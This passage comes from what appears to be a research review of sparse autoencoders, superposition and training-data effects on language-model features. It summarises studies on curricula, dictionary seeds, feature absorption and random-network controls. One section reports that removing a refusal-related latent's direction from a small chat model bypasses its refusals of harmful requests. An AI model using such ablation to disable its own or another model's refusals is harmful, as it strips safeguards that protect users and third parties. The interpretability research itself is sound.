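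Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, replicated both results but disputed the explanation. Starting with blurred images helped only when the test also included them, and a network that saw blurred and sharp images mixed throughout training did better still. Training for 250 passes on blurred images before 500 passes on mixed ones gave lower accuracy than the 500 mixed passes alone. The wider filters produced by early blur lasted, but they were less useful for recognising new faces and scenes.

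Early experience has a weaker lasting effect in some experiments. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes a study by Avberšek and colleagues in which the benefits of early blur lasted only if blurred images remained in the training data. The networks' representations of sharp images did not differ.

*Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha, 2025) tested whether a lower learning rate in the second half of training would preserve early features. The networks were trained on ImageNet, with 50 passes through blurred images and then 50 through sharp ones. Lowering the learning rate at the switch improved accuracy by at most six percentage points, mainly on blurred images. It left 57 of 96 first-layer filters tuned to coarser patterns than under a constant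 rate, not far above the 48 expected by chance. When the early images were grey instead of blurred, the lower rate left 86 of 96 filters less sensitive to colour.

None of these measurements bears directly on superposition. A filter with a wide receptive field can respond to one pattern or to several.

### Critical periods

Training on blurred images early can also cause a lasting loss of accuracy. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then trained every network for another 160 passes through the sharp images. If the blur had lasted longer than about 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. When they blurred the images for 40 passes at different times in training, the damage was greatest around pass 30 and small or absent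 late in training.

The damage also depended on the type of change. Networks recovered fully when early training used upside-down images or shuffled class labels, and pure noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that networks learn from blurred images that fine detail does not exist, but learn nothing about natural images from noise.

To see what had changed inside the networks, they used Fisher information to estimate how strongly the output depended on the weights in each layer. In networks trained normally, the output depended most on the middle layers. Blur shifted this dependence toward the top layer. If the blur ended early, the middle layers regained their importance, but if it lasted a long time, the balance between layers hardly changed afterward.

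Early experience can also affect what individual units respond to. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used networks with two input sources, comparable to two eyes. After a long early deficit in one source, units still responded mainly to one source or the other, and information from the impaired source could no longer be decoded. Covering one eye of a kitten has similar lasting effects. A unit that responds to only one source is not necessarily monosemantic, though, because it can still respond to many unrelated things within that source.

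### A curriculum that changed the number of dimensions

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a curriculum makes neurons more or less polysemantic. The closest is *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measured how many dimensions a network's representation used.

People and networks classified eight cartoon insects that differed in three binary features. One feature was enough to classify six of the insects, and the other two insects were exceptions. In the curriculum group, the share of trials showing exceptions rose from zero to a half over five blocks of 48 trials. In the control group, it was a quarter in every block, so each insect appeared as often in one group as in the other over the five blocks. Each network had 32 hidden ReLU neurons and saw the same sequence of trials as one of the 207 human participants.

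The curriculum helped both people and networks. At the end, 65% of the people who followed it applied the rule and its exceptions correctly, compared with 44% of the control group. The networks' accuracy on exceptions was about seven percentage points higher with the curriculum.

These networks had seen more exceptions shortly before the test, which could explain their advantage. Rubruck and colleagues therefore retrained all the networks with an identical extra block at the end. The advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 points, and a small loss of accuracy on the other insects disappeared.

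The researchers measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which equals n when the variance is spread evenly over n directions. The ratio was 2.37 with the curriculum and 2.27 without it. In their account, networks first learn the simple rule and compress away the other features, which then produce little activity and weak gradients, like the late feature in the one-dimensional model. Concentrated practice on exceptions helps bring these features back.

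A second experiment supports this account. Networks that had first learned a task with a one-feature rule started with a participation ratio of 1.09, and the curriculum improved their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points. Networks that had first learned an XOR of two features started with a ratio of 2.93, and the curriculum improved their accuracy by only 1.8 points. When the hidden layer stayed frozen at its random starting weights, the curriculum's benefit did not depend on the earlier task.

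Like the other measures of dimensionality, the participation ratio provides no evidence about single neurons. The networks also had 32 neurons for three features, so they could represent the features without superposition. The exceptions depend on combinations of features, so learning them probably requires neurons that respond to more than one feature. The curriculum could therefore have made neurons more polysemantic with respect to the three original features.

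A direct test could first train ReLU toy models on data missing half of the features, then on shuffled data containing all of them. Baseline models would train only on the same shuffled data, and all models would train until their loss stopped falling. If the late features still had smaller capacities than equally common and important early ones, order would have had a lasting effect on superposition.

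## How a sparse autoencoder's own training data shapes what it finds

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to the activations that a network produces on some collection of text, which they choose separately from the network's own training text. The latents therefore depend on both datasets, as well as on the autoencoder's penalty and its random starting weights. The autoencoder can miss a feature that the network has because the researchers' text rarely activates it.

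### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which concepts had a latent. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had one, while those that appeared rarely did not.

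The threshold frequency, at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent, was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that still fire. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million latents that still fired, so its threshold was slightly below one in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents that fire.

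*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) presents a model that suggests where the rule comes from. In the model, an active feature adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and λ if it has one. A latent for feature i, which is active with probability pᵢ, therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when the dictionary's N latents represent the N most common features. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest feature with a latent has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

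A network can represent a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Broader latents can also specify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

The text for these autoencoders closely resembled Sonnet's training text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues therefore could not tell which frequency mattered. The earlier test with 3,200 known feature directions, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem because it involves no network. When all features were equally common, the TopK design, unlike the other three, recovered 99.9% of them. When activation probabilities ranged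 from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. The 1/N rule predicts about 54%, which only TopK came close to.

### One network, two datasets

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, changing only the training text. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a general text collection, and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations.

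They tested both dictionaries on the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing this direction stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests. Reconstructing the direction better than one latent from the chat dictionary did took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary. The closest Pile latent responded to harm in general, often to words like "bomb". Removing the closest chat latent's direction from the model bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

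This problem was hard to detect from the usual scores. On chat text, the Pile autoencoder still explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat autoencoder. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the autoencoder to learn a latent for them.

They also trained autoencoders on the base model, the version before chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. For this concept, the text used to train the autoencoder mattered more than whether the model had been through chat training. The study covers one small model and one autoencoder per condition, so it does not show how much of the difference could come from the random seed.

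Even with a single source of text, the choice of training activations affects the autoencoder's results. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting activations at random with favouring those far from the ones already chosen. In Gemma-2-2B, the second method selected activation vectors that were on average 19–29% longer. It produced latents with better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but generally worse reconstructions.

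### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Splitting is fairly harmless when the parts are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L".

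Absorption is harder to notice, because a general latent seems to represent a concept but fails to activate on some inputs where the concept is present. A more specific latent represents the concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, each got its own latent. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, just as the word "short" occurs only with the property "starts with S". Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%.

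The sparsity penalty explains this result. If both features have strength 1 and all latent directions have length 1, the autoencoder can reconstruct the features perfectly in two ways.

| Dictionary | Penalty with feature 0 alone (20% of inputs) | Penalty with both features (5% of inputs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| One latent for feature 0 alone, one for the combination | 1 | 1.41 | 0.27 |

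The autoencoder learned the second dictionary, which has the lower penalty. This advantage depends on co-occurrence, because if feature 1 often occurred alone, the combined latent would wrongly add feature 0 to those inputs.

Absorption also distorts the statistics researchers would estimate from the latents. The latent for feature 0 fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. The two latents never fire together, even though feature 0 is present whenever feature 1 is. A strong positive correlation between the features therefore appears as a negative correlation between the latents.

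The "short" example comes from a real dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 is only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085. The network therefore represents the first letter of "short" even though latent 6510 does not fire on it.

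"A is for Absorption" found feature absorption in every language model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some words because more specific latents fire instead. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. If common words are more likely to get their own latents, the autoencoder's training text also influences which words a general latent misses.

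### Latents that tile a curve

Splitting can go much further when a feature varies continuously, like the position of a month in the year. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points spread around a circle. The autoencoders could keep lowering their loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own latent, up to dozens of latents. Each latent would look monosemantic, so a researcher who counted latents would mistake one feature for dozens.

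A dictionary could use so many latents for common curves that it misses rarer features. To find out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give each feature.

1. The total loss is Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it is active. They assume that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^(1 + α) and that Lᵢ falls as 1/nᵢ^β. A small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time.
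2. At the best allocation, one more latent would lower the loss equally for every feature. This makes nᵢ proportional to 1/i^((1 + α)/(1 + β)).
3. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the few most common features take a fixed share of all latents, and the number found grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary a hundred times larger would find only about 29 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to represent the curve.

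Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in both angle and distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped tiling and their loss soon levelled off. Real features may well vary in strength like this. The 1/N rule from Claude 3 Sonnet does not settle the question. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as 1/N^(1 + α) without heavy tiling and as 1/N^(1 + β) with it, so a threshold near 1/N could occur without heavy tiling if α is close to zero, or with it if β is.

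### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network and the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

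Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine seeds of the Pythia dictionary, about 35% of one dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. Larger dictionaries and those with more active latents overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

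Some latents that appeared in only one dictionary had accurate descriptions, such as "abbreviated country name" in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement between runs. Across 96 TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. These dictionaries were an eighth of the size of the one for Llama, which probably explains part of the difference.

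They also compared stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. The seed therefore mostly affects latents for rare, superficial patterns.

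Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even the unstable latents reflect something real, because together they cover nearly the same subspace in every run. The rotated pair of features is similar, since different axes can describe the same plane. A tiled circle would have the same effect, because the arcs can begin anywhere. However, the subspaces would overlap considerably by chance, since their effective dimension is about 60% of the whole layer. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run, which did almost equally well in another.

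They also offer a partial remedy, which is to pool the latents from several runs and build a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Diminishing returns from more data

Training on more text may not make a sparse autoencoder's latents reliable, even if longer training makes dictionaries agree more. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only slightly worse with 5 million tokens and very close to the reference with 25 million. Most other benchmark scores did not improve consistently with more data, and some were better with less.

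The latents took much longer to settle. The table shows how many matched a latent in the reference dictionary for Gemma-2-2B by Paulo and Belrose's criteria.

| Autoencoder | Tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Cosine of at least 0.7 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
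| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The middle column may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. One of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, so latents may be paired partly because the runs shared those starting weights.

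More data may also not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the small and large runs eventually find the same latents, but only if training reaches a best solution and all best solutions contain the same latents. Tiling a circle violates the second condition, because rotating all the arcs leaves the loss unchanged.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A more basic control is to apply the method to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. To score latents automatically, they had a language model describe each latent from its top examples, then tested whether the description predicted where else the latent fired.

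The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. Much of the score therefore seems to depend on each word having a consistent vector, which it also has in a random network.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparsity may already be in the text. If the input to a layer is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the features' directions but not their sparse values z. An autoencoder can then find interpretable latents that reflect the statistics of the text rather than anything the network learned. In their toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make activations sparser, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more.

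Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models they continued to respond to one or a few. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* defended autoencoders on similar grounds, noting that the sampled latents from random networks each responded to a single token. The commenter added that the scoring method explains part of the result. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models, and they cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

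### Directions that stay near their random start

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network, Gemma-2-2B, but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, every latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
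| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The latents could still learn a good deal under this restriction. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting point allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

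Fixing the directions completely is a stricter control, and it reduced performance more. Explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, but recognising concepts from a single latent worked almost as well. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The benchmarks may also be too crude to show real differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two measures in the standard test suite should not be used, and that the others were noisier and less able to tell autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed. Similar scores for a trained and a restricted autoencoder are therefore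 weak evidence that the two are equally good, and a high score also does little to show that the latents are the network's features.

### Comparing networks through their dictionaries

These controls matter most for claims that one training corpus gave a network more features, or more monosemantic ones, than another did. If researchers fit each network's autoencoder to that network's own training text, the dictionaries could differ even if the networks were identical. As with scores for neurons, both networks should process the same text, which should contain the relevant concepts often enough for a dictionary of the chosen size to learn them. Researchers should also train several autoencoders on each network, using different random seeds. Repeating the analysis on versions of the networks with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the text alone.

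The number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of features, because splitting and tiling add latents, while rare features may have none. A missing latent is also poor evidence that a network lacks a feature. A linear probe is a better test and would have found "starts with S" in the activations for "short".

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from the feature being present in the activations to it explaining the network's computation. The stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. Kissane and colleagues' refusal latent meets this requirement, since removing its direction changed the model's behaviour. The latent's absence from the Pile dictionary is not evidence about the network, because the network was the same in both cases.

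## The composition of a language model's training text: evidence from matched training runs

Changing a sparse autoencoder's training text can change its latents even when the network stays the same. Other experiments change the network's own training text and measure what happens inside the network. Public language models usually differ in size, tokenizer and length of training as well as in their text, so researchers have to train matched models themselves. One matched model may represent features that the other lacks, or both may represent the same features but make them share dimensions differently. Most of the available experiments provide evidence only about which features exist.

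### Training on a model's own output

Language models increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Earlier work found that when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, the range of output narrows and rare cases disappear first. In terms of the toy models, rare features become rarer, so a layer with more features than dimensions should start to lose them.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, looked at what the process does inside two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

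1. The model generates about 5.1 million tokens of text, sampling from its full distribution.
2. The model trains on this text for one pass, with no real text mixed in.
3. The updated model generates the text for the next generation. There are five generations in all.
4. A control starts from the same model and trains with the same settings on the same amount of text, but each generation gets a fresh slice of the Pile.

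After five generations, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The control was needed because Pythia's perplexity rose from 23 to about 30 even when it trained on real text.

The match is close but not perfect, because the two kinds of text differed in length as well as origin. Generated documents were at most 512 tokens long, while real ones could be longer.

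### Frozen and fine-tuned dictionaries

Gupte and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the original models. For each new generation, they used both the frozen autoencoders and versions fine-tuned on that generation's activations. If fine-tuning closes the gap between the self-trained model and its control, the original autoencoders were merely out of date.

Frozen dictionaries became steadily worse on the self-trained Pythia than on its control, in both reconstruction and sparsity. The trend held across three dictionary sizes and three designs, and the largest dictionary degraded most. In Gemma, the damage was small in layer 5, moderate in layer 12 and large in layer 19. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that early layers represent properties of single tokens, which generated text preserves, while later layers depend more on meaning and context.

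Fine-tuning removed most of the reconstruction gap in both models. To test whether individual latents were still useful, the researchers used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news article. For each task, they trained a classifier on the one, two or five latents that best separated the two classes, and another on all latents.

In Pythia, classifiers that used few latents did worse on the self-trained model than on the control, especially those that used only one, and fine-tuning did not repair this. Classifiers that used all latents showed almost no damage, so the information was still present but less concentrated in single latents. In Gemma, the clearest damage was in the middle layer, and fine-tuning largely repaired it.

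Two tests that deleted latents gave less consistent results. One deleted the latents for gender to see whether a profession classifier that had learned to rely on gender would then judge professions correctly. This worked less well in later generations of both models, and fine-tuning didn't reliably help. The other checked whether deleting the latents for one class left the other classes intact, and it showed no clear damage.

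Each sequence of five models was trained with a single seed. The error bars cover only variation from fine-tuning the dictionaries, not variation between training runs. Gemma was trained in a low-precision number format that can round very small updates to zero, which may partly explain why it changed less than Pythia.

### Why reconstruction can recover when single latents do not

Gupte and colleagues explain both results with a linear autoencoder, which keeps only the top k principal components of the activations. A frozen autoencoder still uses its old directions, so its error is the lowest possible error plus the extra error from using outdated directions.

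Suppose activations have two dimensions, with variance 9 along one direction and 1 along the other, and the autoencoder keeps one direction. Keeping the high-variance direction gives the lowest possible error, which is 1. If the network changes so that the high-variance direction turns by 30 degrees, the frozen autoencoder has a penalty of (9 − 1) sin² 30° = 2 above the lowest possible error, so its error triples to 3. Fine-tuning the autoencoder realigns its direction with the high-variance one and removes the penalty. Adding the same variance in every direction would cause no penalty, because the best direction to keep would stay the same.

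The error depends only on which subspace the autoencoder keeps. If the columns of W are its directions and Q is any rotation, then W′ = WQ gives

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so W and W′ reconstruct every input identically. But their latents differ, like the neurons in the rotated pair of features. If one of two uncorrelated latents with equal variance held the answer to a task, a rotation by 45 degrees leaves each new latent with a correlation of only 0.71 with it. A classifier that uses both latents loses nothing, while a classifier limited to one can explain only half of the variance.

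This shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee that individual latents are useful, but it doesn't explain why Pythia's latents became less useful. A real sparse autoencoder is sensitive to rotation because of its sparsity penalty. Fine-tuning may have left the latents too close to their old directions, or the network itself may have spread each concept over more features. Training new autoencoders from scratch on every generation would help decide between these explanations. None of the measurements shows whether features shared dimensions more than before.

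### Adding a second language

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) examines whether learning another language changes how a model represents English. The researchers trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, either on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

To compare two models, they found the rotation that best aligned the models' vectors for 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts lay in each model along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. They averaged the disagreement between the two models and subtracted the disagreement between English-only models trained with different seeds.

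A bilingual model cannot be trained on as much English as an English-only model without more training in total, so each comparison matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training.

| What the models had in common | English documents | Training steps, English-only and bilingual | Median disagreement beyond seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 steps of English | Same | 1,500 and 3,000 | 0.16 |
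| 1,500 steps of English | Different | 1,500 and 3,000 | 0.18 |
| 3,000 steps in total | Same | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 steps in total | Different | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.32 |

The disagreement exceeded seed variation in all four comparisons and was largest in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues report that it averaged 0.386 in these layers and 0.014 in the token embeddings. Cosine similarities between concepts also differed more in the layers than in the embeddings, but the concepts' nearest neighbours changed less, so the result depends on the measure.

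The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the added language. However, each bilingual condition had only one seed, so some of these differences in direction may be chance. The evidence that a second language changes English representations is therefore stronger than the evidence that each language changes them in its own way. The alignment also removes rotations, so the method provides no evidence about single neurons. It measures how directions relate to each other, but not how crowded they are.

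### Changing the share of English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the proportions of five languages in the training text. English made up between 20% and 90%, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese divided the rest equally. The architecture and the balance of languages in the tokenizer's training text were the same for every mixture.

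They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder except that its latents predict the outputs of the current layer and all later ones. For every model, they fitted the transcoder to equal amounts of text in each language. They then scored each latent by how evenly it was active across the languages. A latent scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

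In the 12-layer models, scores were low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output for every training mixture. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, so shared features do not require a dominant language. Models with four layers did not show the pattern.

The mixture did affect which features the languages had in common. The overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew. The change is small, and Harrasse and colleagues did not study in detail how much their results depend on the seed. A latent that responds to one meaning in five languages is no more polysemantic than one that responds to it in only one, so the scores do not measure superposition.

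Timing is harder to isolate than proportions. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) describes 16 small models that learned one language first and then either switched to another or continued with a mix of both. The first language made up 50% of the text for the models that switched and 75% for those that continued with a mix, so the two groups differed in proportions as well as timing.

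### Adding text that filters remove

Developers often filter toxic text out of training data. The toy models suggest a drawback, because a feature that becomes rare gets less room in the model's representation. Li, Chen and colleagues began by testing this in a tiny transformer with four hidden dimensions (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025). Its training data came from three artificial sources with four sequences each, so it had 12 features to store. They varied how much data one source contributed and trained ten models per setting.

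A feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. With 12 directions in four dimensions, average entanglement cannot fall below 0.43. Common features had values around 0.8. The rare source's features started higher and fell toward this level as their share of the data grew. This is one of the few experiments that changed a transformer's training data and measured how features share dimensions.

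They then trained OLMo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from the internet forum 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%, with two seeds per mixture. Linear probes on the model's attention heads recognised toxic text slightly better after training with 25% 4chan posts, by roughly one percentage point on average. They did not measure overlap between directions in this model. The improvement could reflect less overlap, or a stronger or more complete representation of toxicity.

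The difference was clearer when they steered the models away from toxicity by shifting activations along the probes' directions. The table shows the toxicity of each model's responses (from 0 to 100) and the model's loss on ordinary text.

| Steering | Filtered text only: toxicity | Filtered text only: loss | With 10% 4chan: toxicity | With 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
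| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan data removed more toxicity than strong steering of the model trained without it, and raised loss much less. If this were because the toxicity direction overlapped less with other features, one would also expect steering at the same strength to do less collateral damage in the model trained with 4chan data. Medium and strong steering did more damage in that model, so less overlap is not the obvious explanation.

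The mixtures differed in more than toxicity. Li and colleagues added the 4chan posts without removing other text, so total training grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. 4chan posts also differ from filtered web pages in style and subject. A useful control would add the same amount of harmless forum text.

### How often two names occur together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied existing models without retraining them. They counted how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" occurred together in the training text of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and compared the counts with how each model represented the relation between the paired terms.

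For a relation such as "capital of", they approximated the model's computation by a linear function o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the hidden state for the subject and o is the hidden state that produces the answer. They tested the function by using it to edit the subject's hidden state and counting how often the model's answer changed as intended. For example, the edit might make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet.

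This score correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59). Scores were consistently high above about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds also had high scores.

The threshold in the OLMo models was the same early and late in training, so frequency seems to matter more than the length of training. However, relations that occur often may also be simpler or more regular. Removing some of a relation's co-occurrences and retraining the model would be a better test of frequency's effect. A linear function can also work well even if its directions overlap with many others, so a linear relation need not have its own dimension.

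### When features form during pretraining

A comparison between two corpora can mislead if a model learns one more slowly than the other, so it helps to know when features normally appear during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Each model's architecture and data source stayed fixed, and only the amount of training varied.

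Separate autoencoders would be hard to match between checkpoints, since Paulo and Belrose found that even autoencoders trained on the same network differ greatly. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) has this problem because it uses a separate autoencoder for each of six checkpoints. Ge and colleagues instead trained a crosscoder, which shares one set of latents across all checkpoints but gives each latent a separate direction at each checkpoint. The length of that direction indicates how strongly the network represents the feature at that checkpoint.

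Some features existed in the random starting network and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the surviving features also turned to almost perpendicular directions. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and more context-dependent ones between 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 sampled features, those a language model rated more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

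*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied the method to checkpoints of Pythia-1B taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its total effect at the first checkpoint and 15% at the last.

Ge and colleagues also measured how features shared dimensions by adding up the capacities of all the crosscoder's features. The total first fell, then rose after the turning point to about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They conclude that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

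The total is hard to interpret, however. If the 98,304 features had random directions of equal length in 768 dimensions, each would have a capacity of about 1/129, and their capacities would add up to 99% of the dimensions. A total of 70% therefore does not show that training arranged the features well. With this many features, the total mainly reflects how evenly their directions fill the space, so its fall and later rise suggest that the directions first bunched together and then spread out.

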